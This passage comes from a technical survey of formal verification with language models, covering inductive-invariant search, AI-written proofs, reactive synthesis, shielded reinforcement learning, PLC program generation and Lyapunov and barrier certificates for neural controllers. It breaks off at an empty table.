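2. It looks for a state in the previous frame that could lead to the bad state, and continues backwards. If it gets back to an initial state, the protocol really is unsafe.
3. If it finds a state with no predecessor in the previous frame, the language model proposes 10 to 15 clauses that would exclude that state.
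4. TLC discards any clause that a reachable state violates. Apalache checks that each remaining clause holds at the start and that no step from the previous frame can break it.
5. Once no bad states remain, the tool adds a new frame and carries forward every clause that still holds there. If two neighbouring frames are identical, their shared condition is an inductive invariant for the finite instance. Otherwise the loop repeats.

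If the language model never finds a usable clause, the tool excludes the known bad states directly, so the method can still finish on a finite instance.

In the first bad state for two-phase commit, node 1 had received an abort signal although the flag that records a reason for aborting was not set. Node 1 could then abort and break a safety rule. The model proposed a clause requiring that the abort signal has gone to either no nodes or all of them. IC3Syn needed seven such rounds, but could reuse existing clauses in five of them. It finished in 171 seconds with eight clauses.

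The 44 earlier attempts had failed because the model kept adding clauses that were too strong. One clause allowed an abort signal only if some node had not voted yes, but an abort can also happen when every node votes yes and one then crashes.

Cao and colleagues compared IC3Syn with other tools on 29 protocols, with a limit of ten minutes for most of them and two hours for the two hardest:

| Method | Protocols solved |
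|---|---|
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 29 |
| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash | 27 of 29 |
| IC3PO (uses symmetry, no language model) | 26 of 29 |
| Endive (needs building blocks chosen by an expert) | 24 of 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone, with feedback | 23 of 29 |
| SWISS (searches through templates) | 17 of 29 |

The weaker model inside the loop beat the stronger one used alone, which is good evidence that dividing up the task matters. However, IC3PO was often faster than IC3Syn and took 2 seconds on the two-phase commit protocol above, so IC3Syn is not always the best choice.

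The hardest protocol was MongoDB's version of Raft reconfiguration. It took IC3Syn 4,525 seconds, and a single check could take more than 400 seconds. Of the 15 clauses IC3Syn found, 8 concerned one server at a time and were found quickly. The last three were the hardest because they concerned whole quorums, the groups of servers large enough to make a decision. For any two servers, one of these clauses requires every quorum of the first to contain a node that either has caught up with the second's term or has a newer configuration.

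IC3Syn's own checks cover only finite instances, so Cao and colleagues used TLAPS to prove that the invariants of all 29 protocols hold for any number of nodes. AI agents wrote the entire MongoDB proof, which has more than 3,000 lines. Before the agents started, an automatic pass removed 8 of the 15 clauses that the others had made unnecessary. All 29 protocols already existed, so the results do not show how well the method would work on a newly synthesised protocol that might be wrong.

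### When a proof fails

When TLC rejects a candidate, it returns a run that breaks the specification. A failed proof is much harder to interpret, because the program may be wrong, the invariant may be too weak, or the prover may have failed to find a valid proof. Proof systems such as TLAPS often report only the step they could not prove.

Some tools return a counterexample to the second requirement for an inductive invariant, such as the lock state in which process 1 is critical and the lock is 0. But this counterexample only shows that the proposed invariant is too weak. If a search turned that state into a pruning constraint, it would reject a correct lock.

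A long proof attempt can also end without showing whether a statement is true. *claude vs student rocq proof* describes four days of work by Claude on a proof in Rocq, the proof checker formerly called Coq. The work cost about $3,000 and took more than 3,000 rounds of compiling and fixing, but five supporting statements were still unproved at the end and could be either true or false. A program search that treated such an attempt as a rejection could therefore reject a safe program.

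### What an algorithm can decide

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. Several problems that a program search would like to solve are not:

| Question | Decidable in general? |
|---|---|
| Does a given finite-state system meet its specification? | Yes |
| Can any of a finite list of candidates pass on a finite instance? | Yes, by checking each one |
| Does any finite-state distributed system meet a given specification? | No |
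| Is a given protocol correct for every number of nodes? | No |
| Does any protocol meet a given specification for every number of nodes? | No |

"Yes" does not mean that a problem can be solved quickly, as state explosion shows. "No" means that no single method works in every case, but people and programs can still solve many individual cases, including the 29 protocols above.

If a protocol and its invariant are written in a restricted logic called EPR, a solver can always determine whether the invariant is inductive. Someone still has to find the invariant, and Cao and colleagues object that EPR excludes common ways of writing TLA+ and can force users to write unnatural models.

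### Proofs written by AI

Formal proofs have usually taken experts years, so most projects stop at model checking or use no formal methods. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to prove properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Each test calls a library through a small program. The researchers turned each test's expected result into a formal property, and Claude wrote proofs that Rocq checked. A proof covers every input, including the ones a test doesn't try. Even a 10-byte file has about 10²⁴ possible contents, too many for any checker to try one by one.

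EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs apply only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. Other ways of calling the same libraries may still fail, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Claude could not prove every target, and it patched some libraries before proving them, so those proofs apply to the repaired code.

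A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the total length at about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat.

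The restriction to RISC-V may not last. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a complete Linux program, though only one, on the far more common x86 processors.

A search still needs a model checker even when proofs become easier to produce. In Scythe's 28-second task, twelve of the thirteen checks rejected a candidate, and a prover could only have failed on those twelve without explaining why. It makes more sense to let TLC reject the bad candidates and then attempt a proof for the one that survives. Egolf and colleagues used TLAPS this way, and AI agents can now do much of the proof work.

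People still have to read what the proof assumes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to review because Lean checks them. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines containing the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves, and Lean cannot check that these are right. If they contain an error, a valid proof could fail to show that the code is secure.

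Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for the verification company Runtime Verification, write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty has already moved to specifications and models. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise a software kit in Lean and sometimes TLA+, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that a run in which the language model also chooses the formal model and the specification cannot yet establish that the code is correct.

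## How are controllers built from a temporal specification or kept safe while they learn?

The searches described so far propose a candidate program and then check it. A controller is a program that repeatedly observes a system and acts on it. Reactive synthesis can sometimes derive a correct controller directly from the specification, but only for goals that someone can write down in advance. A controller that has to learn, for example to save energy, can instead train with a component that blocks unsafe actions, or train without one and be checked afterwards.

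### Synthesis as a game

Specifications for controllers usually use linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The robot's safety rule used two of them, G ("always") and X ("in the next step"). Another operator, F, means "eventually". The formula *p* U *q* means that *q* eventually holds and *p* holds until then.

An arbiter, which decides who may use a shared resource, makes a small example. Murphy, Holzer and colleagues (2024), in *Combining LLM Code Generation with Formal Specifications and Reactive Program Synthesis*, used arbiters to test language models. With two clients, where *r* stands for a request and *g* for a grant, the main requirements are:

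> G ¬(*g*₁ ∧ *g*₂)
>
> G(*r*₁ → F *g*₁)
>
> G(*r*₂ → F *g*₂)

The arbiter never grants both clients at once, eventually grants every request, and grants a client only if that client has an open request. The environment does not let a client make a new request while an earlier one is still open.

Synthesis treats this as a game. In each step the environment chooses the requests and then the arbiter chooses the grants. The game never ends, and the arbiter wins if the whole run satisfies the specification. If the arbiter has a winning strategy, meaning one that wins whatever the environment does, the specification is realizable and the strategy is the controller.

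A specification can be unrealizable even if some runs satisfy it. For example, G(*g*₁ ↔ X *r*₁) requires the arbiter to grant client 1 exactly when that client will make a request in the next step. Many runs satisfy this, but no arbiter can guarantee it, because the environment chooses the next request after seeing the grant.

### A winning strategy for two clients

An arbiter that always favours client 1 loses. Client 1 can make a new request after every grant, and client 2 then waits forever, as process 2 did in the lock. The arbiter wins if it serves whoever is already waiting:

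| Waiting from the step before | New requests | Grant | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | None | Nobody |
| Nobody | Client 1 | Client 1 | Nobody |
| Nobody | Client 2 | Client 2 | Nobody |
| Nobody | Both | Client 1 | Client 2 |
| Client 1 | None | Client 1 | Nobody |
| Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 1 | Client 2 |
| Client 2 | None | Client 2 | Nobody |
| Client 2 | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 1 |

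The arbiter grants every request in the same step or the next one. It needs three memory states: no client is waiting, client 1 is waiting, or client 2 is waiting. A synthesis algorithm determines what state the controller must store, so nobody has to supply a variable for whose turn it is, like the one missing from the lock sketch.

The algorithm works backwards from the goals. For the goal "client 1 is not waiting", it collects the states from which the arbiter can force that outcome in one step, then in two, and so on until the set stops growing. It does the same for client 2, then removes any state from which the arbiter can reach one goal but not then the other. It repeats this until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region, and the specification is realizable if the starting state is among them.

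### The cost of synthesis

Building a single controller that sees every input is easier than building a distributed system. An algorithm can always decide whether such a controller exists for a given LTL specification, but it may take a very long time. Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that the worst case is doubly exponential, so the time can grow like 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> with the length *n* of the specification. That expression is 256 for *n* = 3 and about 4.3 billion for *n* = 5. Typical cases can be much easier, as ltlsynt's speed on the competition tasks showed.

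Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar proposed a restricted form in 2006 that avoids the worst of this cost. Its name is GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification contains starting conditions, rules about single steps, and one formula about the long run:

> (G F *a*₁ ∧ … ∧ G F *a*<sub>*m*</sub>) → (G F *b*₁ ∧ … ∧ G F *b*<sub>*n*</sub>)

G F *a* means that *a* holds infinitely often. If the environment keeps meeting its assumptions *a*, the controller must keep reaching its goals *b*. The arbiter fits this form, with "client 1 is not waiting" and "client 2 is not waiting" as its goals. The number of operations on sets of states grows at most with the square of the number of states. But the number of states can double with each yes-or-no variable, so 20 variables can give about a million states.

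A synthesised controller can satisfy its specification and still be useless, like the locks that never let anyone in. Suppose the arbiter's specification also assumed that each client makes requests infinitely often. A client cannot make a new request while one is open, so if the arbiter never granted anything, each client could make only one request. The assumption would then be false, which would make the whole formula true, and the synthesis algorithm could return this arbiter as correct.

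### Letting a language model write the specification

Murphy and colleagues combined synthesis with GPT-4, which turned an English description into Temporal Stream Logic. This logic specifies when a program applies each function but not what the functions compute. A synthesis tool built the controller from the specification, and GPT-4 wrote the rest of the program. The guarantee on the order of events holds whatever the functions do, but a bug inside a function could still make the program wrong.

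On arbiters with 10, 20 and 30 conditions, this method succeeded in 61.5%, 45.4% and 16.7% of runs, while GPT-4 writing the whole program never succeeded. Murphy and colleagues report 25 runs per trial, but none of those three percentages is possible with 25 runs, so the true sample sizes are unclear. Results on small applications were mixed. Over 15 tries, the method produced a working Game of Life more often than GPT-4 alone (73% versus 40%), but a working rotating cube less often (33% versus 80%). GPT-4 is far weaker than the models that have since overtaken ltlsynt.

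Someone still has to read the rules to catch redundant ones. In one of Murphy and colleagues' examples, trucks share a road. Under one rule, if a coin flip comes up true and truck 1 gets the road, truck 2 must wait until truck 3 has had a turn. The next rule imposes the same wait every time truck 1 gets the road, so the coin flip makes no difference. Synthesis would not reveal this, because the two rules do not conflict.

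### Shielding a controller that learns

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a hot-water tank whose heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way. A controller can learn by trial and error which levels use the least energy, but it must never let the tank overflow or run dry while learning. The paper's solution is a shield, a small synthesised component that stops the learner from taking unsafe actions.

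The tank holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield as follows:

1. They translate the safety specification into an automaton that tracks whether the run so far has broken a rule.
2. They write an abstraction, a simplified finite model of everything the environment might do after each action. For the tank, it contains the flow limits but nothing about energy.
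3. They combine the two into a safety game, in which the environment chooses what the controller observes and the controller chooses an action. The game for the tank has 602 states.
4. They compute the winning region *W*, the states from which the controller can stay safe forever.
5. In each state, the shield allows only the actions that lead to a state in *W*.

The fourth step is a short loop:

```
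W := all safe states
repeat
    remove from W every state where, for some observation,
    every action leads outside W
until W stops changing
```

The loop lets the shield block actions that could lead to a violation later. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres and fill the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing the valve at 3 litres could likewise let the tank drain before the valve may open again, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4. TraceFix's monitor does not look ahead in this way, because it blocks only the messages and lock requests that an agent is never allowed to make.

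A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the learner's choice when that choice is unsafe. Replacement works even with a finished policy that can't be retrained. During training, the learner can receive either a penalty for its unsafe choice or the reward that followed the replacement. In both cases the trained policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

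Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The shield computation times they report are about two seconds or less. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. Most shielded learners also improved faster, partly because a learner can get information about several actions from one blocked action. In Seaquest, the shield did not affect the score but prevented every violation of its two rules about when the submarine must or must not surface.

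### When the model of the environment is missing or wrong

The shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. The safety game counts any other behaviour as a win for the controller, because no strategy can prepare for events outside the model. A leak that drained 2 litres per second would therefore leave the tank without a guarantee. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach and argue that some knowledge of which actions are unsafe is unavoidable.

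*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probability of each outcome from samples. It uses a range of values for each probability instead of a single estimate, and requires the controller to be safe enough under the worst values in the range. The resulting shield guarantees safety with high confidence, and the controller's rewards improve as more samples arrive.

Other methods drop the explicit model. *RECREG* (2026) can guarantee safety from the start of training if the environment's dynamics are known. Otherwise, it learns an estimate of how safe each action is, and this estimate provably converges. The guarantee in *ProSh* (2025) also depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate, and safety early in training remains future work. This is a serious limitation because the estimate is least reliable when the controller is untrained and makes the most mistakes.

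Shields are also still rarely used in practice. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the expertise needed to build probabilistic models and to the lack of software connecting shield synthesis with ordinary training tools. The paper links Tempest, which computes shields, to standard reinforcement learning software.

### Calculating the probability of failure

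Alshiekh and colleagues' shields forbid an action if any outcome in the abstraction could make a violation unavoidable. If every action carries some risk, the winning region is empty and the useful question is how large the risk is. Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm calculate it. They take a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, the probability *p*(*s*) of eventually failing from state *s* satisfies

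> *p*(*s*) = Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *P*(*s*, *s*′) · *p*(*s*′)

where *P*(*s*, *s*′) is the probability of moving from *s* to *s*′. The value of *p* is 1 in failed states and 0 in states from which failure is impossible. The checker solves these equations for all states together. If no policy is fixed, it can find the lowest and highest probability that any policy could achieve. It can also calculate averages, such as the expected energy use.

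Suppose a robot keeps trying to pass through a doorway until it succeeds or crashes:

| Policy | Succeeds in one try | Has to try again | Crashes in one try | Eventually crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% | 8% | 2% | 2.17% |
| Slow | 40% | 59% | 1% | 2.44% |

For the fast policy, the overall crash probability is *p* = 0.02 + 0.08*p*, so *p* = 0.02 / 0.92. The slow policy halves the risk of each try but needs more tries, so it crashes more often overall. Checking single steps would wrongly rate the slow policy as safer. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses this difference between stepwise and multi-step checks as one of three ways to classify verification methods.

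The same calculation works for a neural network if the model has few enough states. The checker runs the network on each state the policy can reach to get its action, so it does not need to analyse the network's weights. The policy should be memoryless, meaning that its action depends only on the current state. Otherwise the checker has to count the same situation as a different state for each history, and there can be too many states to check. The policy can also be a language model. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) cites work by Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb on verifying memoryless decisions by language models.

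### Turning a network into a decision tree

A checker cannot visit states one by one if they contain continuous quantities such as position and speed. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) avoids this problem by replacing the network with a decision tree. Each branch compares a measurement with a threshold, and each leaf gives an action. A leaf therefore covers a region with straight boundaries, which a solver can treat as a whole.

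Their algorithm, VIPER, trains the tree to imitate the network:

1. The network controls the system, and VIPER records each state with the network's action.
2. VIPER trains a tree on these records, using the important states more often.
3. The tree controls the system and reaches new states, including some that follow from its own mistakes. VIPER records what the network would have done in each.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

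A state's importance is the gap between the values the network assigns to the best and worst actions in that state. If the values are 10 and 9, choosing the worst action loses 1. If they are 10 and 0, it loses 10, and the state is ten times as likely to enter the training data. The tree can then use more of its branches for states where mistakes lose the most value. VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and were about a tenth the size of those from DAGGER, an earlier method that weights all mistakes equally.

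Bastani and colleagues proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. They encoded the game and the tree as linear constraints and used a solver to check whether a ball that starts in the upper half could fail to return there within 40 steps. If it always returns, the same argument applies again, so the paddle never misses. The solver first found a counterexample, so they made the paddle slightly longer, and the proof applies to this slightly easier game.

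Their other proofs were more limited. For a cart that balances a pole, they checked that the pole stays upright for ten time steps under a linear approximation of the physics. They also used a Lyapunov function, a kind of certificate explained in the next section, to find a region of stability. They had no model of how the real Atari Pong behaves, so there they checked only whether small changes in the input could change the tree's action.

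All these proofs are about the tree, so the tree has to run in place of the network. Even if the two usually agree, the network could fail in a state where they differ. The trees grow quickly for more complicated tasks. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports about 1,800 branching nodes per agent for trees 15 levels deep, and about 4,200 for 20 levels.

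*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, simplify an extracted tree one edit at a time, rerun it after each edit, and keep the edit only if performance is not meaningfully worse. That test measures reward, so a tree that passed a safety check before pruning needs to be checked again afterward.

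### Language models that write industrial control programs

Factories, pipelines and power grids use programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that repeatedly read sensors, run a program and set outputs. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to have language models write these programs and revise them using a checker's feedback. A compiler checks each program, the model checker nuXmv then tests it against requirements translated from the plant's description, and the language model receives any errors.

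Fakih and colleagues report that their method raised the success rate, meaning the share of 40 test programs that compiled, from 47% to 72%. This rate does not measure how many programs satisfied their requirements. After one program passed nuXmv's checks, they also ran it on the automated warehouse in a miniature factory.

*Agents4PLC* (2024) describes a similar loop of writing and checking. It uses PLCverif, which translates PLC code into input for model checkers, so nobody has to write a separate model by hand. The physics laboratory CERN built PLCverif to check its own control systems, including some safety systems (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, *PLCverif*, 2022).

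*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems using seven newer language models. In 117 tasks, the systems wrote separate program units, which PLCverif and nuXmv checked. In another 65, they wrote code to work inside a larger project and were scored on how closely its outputs matched those of a reference program.

| System | Passed nuXmv's checks, average of seven models | Passed nuXmv's checks, GPT-5.5 | Project score out of 100, average |
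|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | 30.2% | 44.4% | 22.4 |
| SemaPLC without its tools and instructions | 55.3% | 71.8% | – |
| AutoPLC | 62.4% | 79.5% | 31.4 |
| Agents4PLC | 63.9% | 78.6% | 30.3 |
| SemaPLC | 72.6% | 82.1% | 52.2 |

A program passes if nuXmv confirms at least 80% of its properties. Tasks average about five properties, so a program can pass while violating one, even the emergency stop. The pass rates therefore don't measure how many programs are safe. The rule can also be too strict, because an inconclusive check counts as a failure. In a separate set of SemaPLC's programs, nuXmv reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties of programs with timers, which are common in industrial control.

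Tu and colleagues revised 53 of the 117 tasks after finding wrong constants, contradictions and properties that were always true. Earlier scores may reflect some of these faults.

While it writes a program, SemaPLC checks the code by running it with chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the required ones, without using a model checker. In one task, low flow required a setting of 500 and a faulty sensor required 2,500. A test with low flow produced 2,500, which led SemaPLC to the error. SemaPLC also discards all earlier verdicts when the code changes, so a pass for one version does not count for the next.

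Agents4PLC calls nuXmv inside its loop, yet its programs passed fewer nuXmv checks than SemaPLC's, and it typically took 454 seconds per task, compared with 71 for SemaPLC. This suggests that fast tests can guide much of the repair, with the model checker used to check the result. It does not show that the model checker was unhelpful, since the two systems also differ in their instructions and tools, and SemaPLC's developers ran the comparison. *PLCWorld* (2026) takes testing further by connecting generated programs to a simulated plant, where each output changes what the program observes next.

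### What each design guarantees

| Design | What the proof covers | Safety during training | What must stay the same afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive synthesis | Every run in which the environment meets the assumptions | No training takes place | The controller |
| Shielding with a known model | Safety in every run that fits the abstraction | Guaranteed from the first step | The shield, while the policy can keep changing |
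| Check after training | The finished policy, for the properties and model checked | None | The policy |

For the water tank, a synthesised controller would keep the level within its limits but might waste energy, because nobody knows enough about the heater to include energy use in the specification. A learner with a shield can find a low-energy policy by training on the real tank. A learner that is checked only after training might overflow the tank many times first, so it should train in a simulator. If it then fails the check, more training might not fix the fault, but a shield could correct the unsafe actions without retraining.

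Checking after training is most useful when the finished controller has to run without extra components, or when the requirement concerns a probability that depends on the whole policy. It can also be used with a shield, by checking the policy and shield as one controller.

None of the three designs protects the tank from a leak that isn't in the model. A shield can at least raise an alarm, because it follows the abstraction while the system runs and can detect an observation that the abstraction rules out.

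## How is a neural network controller proved safe or stable?

The water tank's shield relied on a finite model, but a drone's position, speed and tilt vary continuously. Dividing each variable into 100 intervals makes the number of states finite, but a drone model with twelve variables would then have 100¹², or 10²⁴, states.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes using a certificate instead of building a finite model. A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state. If the function meets certain conditions, every run of the system has the required property. As with the lock's inductive invariant, each condition concerns only one state and what happens immediately after it, so the verifier never has to follow a whole run. Abate calls the approach a "neural proof" when the certificate is a trained neural network.

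### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function *V* proves that a system settles at a target state. It behaves like a store of energy that always runs down. Suppose the state changes as d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*), where *f* includes the controller's actions, and the target is *x* = 0. The conditions are:

> *V*(0) = 0
>
> *V*(*x*) > 0 for every other *x* in the region
>
> *V̇*(*x*) = ∇*V*(*x*) · *f*(*x*) < 0 for every other *x* in the region

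∇*V* is the slope of *V* in each direction, and *V̇* is the rate at which *V* changes along a run. If the system moves in discrete steps from *x* to *F*(*x*), the last condition becomes *V*(*F*(*x*)) − *V*(*x*) < 0.

A barrier function *B* proves that a system never enters an unsafe state. In the form that Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) use in *LLM2Cert*, the conditions are:

> *B*(*x*) ≥ 0 in every starting state
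>
> *B*(*x*) < 0 in every unsafe state
>
> *Ḃ*(*x*) > 0 wherever *B*(*x*) = 0

A run can reach an unsafe state only if *B* falls through zero, but *B* is always rising where it equals zero. Some papers reverse the signs.

### A check by hand

Take a system with one variable, d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *u*, where *u* is the controller's output. Without control, *x* moves away from 0 ever faster. The linear controller *u* = −2*x* changes the system to d*x*/d*t* = −*x*. With *V*(*x*) = *x*², whose slope is 2*x*,

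> *V̇*(*x*) = 2*x* · (−*x*) = −2*x*²

This is negative everywhere except at 0, so every run settles there. The weaker controller *u* = −*x*/2 gives *V̇* = *x*², which is positive, so the check fails.

Suppose the system starts between −1 and 1 and must never reach 2 or −2. The function *B*(*x*) = 2 − *x*² is at least 1 at the start and at most −2 in the unsafe states. When *B* is zero, *x*² = 2 and *Ḃ* = 2*x*² = 4, so all three conditions hold.

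Most real systems are not linear. If the system is d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *x*³ + *u*, the controller *u* = −2*x* gives

> *V̇*(*x*) = −2*x*²(1 − *x*²)

which is negative only between −1 and 1. A run that starts at 0.9 returns to 0, but one that starts at 1.1 escapes. The set of starting states from which a system reaches its target is its region of attraction, and a proof of stability usually covers only part of it.

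With several variables, a run can leave a box even if *V* decreases everywhere in it, so the proof needs a set of the form *V*(*x*) ≤ *c* that lies inside the box. No run can leave that set, because *V* cannot increase there.

### Training with counterexamples

When a neural network replaces the linear controller, the formula for *V̇* contains the whole network, and nobody can check it by hand. The certificate can also be a neural network. Training it is easier than training on a model checker's verdict because the conditions are inequalities, so the value of *V̇* at each sampled state measures how badly the condition fails and changes smoothly with the weights.

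In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020), the loss at a sampled state *s* is

> LR(*V̇*(*s*) + ε) + LR(−*V*(*s*) + ε)

The function LR leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. A violation therefore adds its full size to the loss, while a satisfied condition lowers the loss slightly. With ε set to 0.01, a condition must hold by a small margin to avoid a penalty.

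A certificate *V* can satisfy the conditions at every sample and still violate them between samples. After each round of training, a CEGIS loop therefore uses a verifier to search the region for any state, other than the target, where *V̇* ≥ 0 or *V* ≤ 0. If none exists, the proof is complete. Otherwise, Abate and colleagues add the state it finds and 20 random points near it to the samples. Adding only the counterexample tends to make the network fit that one point, and the next violation appears close by.

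Their verifier is Z3, which Katz and Peled also used. Z3 is an SMT solver, which decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula that includes arithmetic. Its answers are exact for polynomials, so any counterexample it finds is real, and if it reports that none exists, that is a proof.

### Three rounds on a small system

Abate and colleagues demonstrate the loop on a system with two variables and no controller to learn:

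> d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *xy*
>
> d*y*/d*t* = −*y*

The task was to prove that every run starting within 100 units of the origin settles there. The network had two hidden neurons that square their inputs, so *V* was a sum of two squares. The first candidate satisfied the conditions at every random sample, but Z3 found a state where *V* did not decrease. The retrained network satisfied the conditions at that state but failed at another. After the third round of training, Z3 found no violation.

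A simple candidate shows what the network has to learn. If *V* = *x*² + *y*², then *V̇* = 2*x*²(*y* − 1) − 2*y*². At *x* = 3 and *y* = 2, this is 18 − 8 = 10, so *V* is rising. While *y* is large, the term *xy* pushes *x* outwards, and *V* has to count a large *y* as further from the target. Giving *y*² a weight *k* changes the rate to

> *V̇* = 2*x*²(*y* − 1) − 2*ky*²

With *k* = 2,500, this is negative everywhere in the circle except at the origin. When *y* is 0, only −2*x*² remains. Otherwise, *y* − 1 is at most *y*²/4 and *x*² is below 10,000, so the first term is smaller than 5,000*y*².

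Larger regions were harder to check. Checking the network with two neurons took 3.7 seconds for a radius of 100 and 48 seconds for 200, but did not succeed within the limits for 500. For a network with 50 neurons, checking a radius of 500 succeeded in 12 seconds. Adding a second layer made checking slower, and no check of a two-layer network succeeded at a radius of 200 or more.

### Docking a spacecraft

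*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applies the loop to a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The controller must dock one spacecraft with another by firing thrusters in two directions. The spacecraft's state consists of two positions and two velocities, and its speed limit falls as it gets closer, to about 0.2 metres per second at the dock.

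Simulation had shown that controllers easily learned to dock but had trouble learning to stay under the speed limit. A controller with two layers of 32 neurons docked in all 4,000 trials but obeyed the limit in only 5% of them. One with two layers of 64 neurons did both in every trial, but the trials don't prove that it always will.

The certificate combines both kinds of condition. *V* is at most 1 in every starting state and slightly above 1 in every unsafe state. From any state with *V* ≤ 1 outside the docking area, the next step must lower *V* by at least 10⁻⁷. A fixed minimum is necessary because *V* could otherwise keep falling without ever reaching a given level, just as the sequence 1.1, 1.01, 1.001, ... never reaches 1. This minimum is too small to give a useful estimate of docking time. At that rate, *V* would take 110 million steps to fall from 1 to −10, but most of the simulated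 controllers docked in about 50 to 60 steps.

The controller had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the certificate had two of 30. Each neuron outputs its input if that is positive (active) and zero otherwise (inactive). Checking a step means running the controller once and the certificate twice, which involves 160 neurons and so up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, rules out many combinations at a time. It either proves that no input violates a condition or returns an input that does.

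Even so, the basic method produced a verified certificate within the 12-hour limit in only one run, which used the smallest starting area. Mandal and colleagues improved it by fixing the certificate's value in the docking area and in the unsafe states, so that the network had less to learn. With this change, all five runs succeeded for starting positions within 2 metres in each direction, two of five succeeded for 3 metres, and none did for 4.

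They then chained several controllers together. The first docks the spacecraft from a small area. The next only has to bring the spacecraft into the area where the existing certificate guarantees docking, and further controllers extend the area outwards. Five stages covered starting positions up to 11 metres away in each direction, and all five runs of the last stage succeeded. The total time, counting only the fastest run of each earlier stage, was 5.7 hours for the fastest run and 7.7 hours on average.

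### Finding a larger region

A counterexample loop can fail if it starts from a poor controller, because new violations appear faster than training removes them. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a nearly correct controller and certificate before looking for counterexamples.

Their method uses a theorem by Vladimir Zubov, which describes a special Lyapunov function *W*. It is 0 at the target, below 1 throughout the region of attraction, and approaches 1 at the region's edge. It satisfies

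> ∇*W*(*x*) · *f*(*x*) = −Ψ(*x*)(1 − *W*(*x*))

where Ψ is positive everywhere except at the target. In the earlier example with *x*³, the function *W* = *x*² satisfies this equation with Ψ = 2*x*². It reaches 1 at −1 and 1, exactly where runs begin to escape. An ordinary Lyapunov function may cover only a small part of the region, but *W* marks all of it.

In the first stage, training draws half its samples from inside the current estimate of the region and half from states where the network's value is close to 1. Random sampling works badly with many variables because the region fills so little of the space. For a cart balancing a pole, the region filled less than 1% of the final training box. The box grows during training to include the furthest points that successful simulated runs reach.

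The second stage uses a fast search to find counterexamples by following the slope towards larger violations, then repairs them. This search can miss a violation, so the final proof needs a verifier. Li and colleagues extended the verifier α,β-CROWN, which calculates upper and lower bounds on a network's output over a whole block of states. If the upper bound on *V̇* is below zero, the block passes. Otherwise the verifier splits the block and checks each part.

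Every final system succeeded in all five training runs, but "success" means different things in different rows:

| System | Variables | Success rate | Strongest check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
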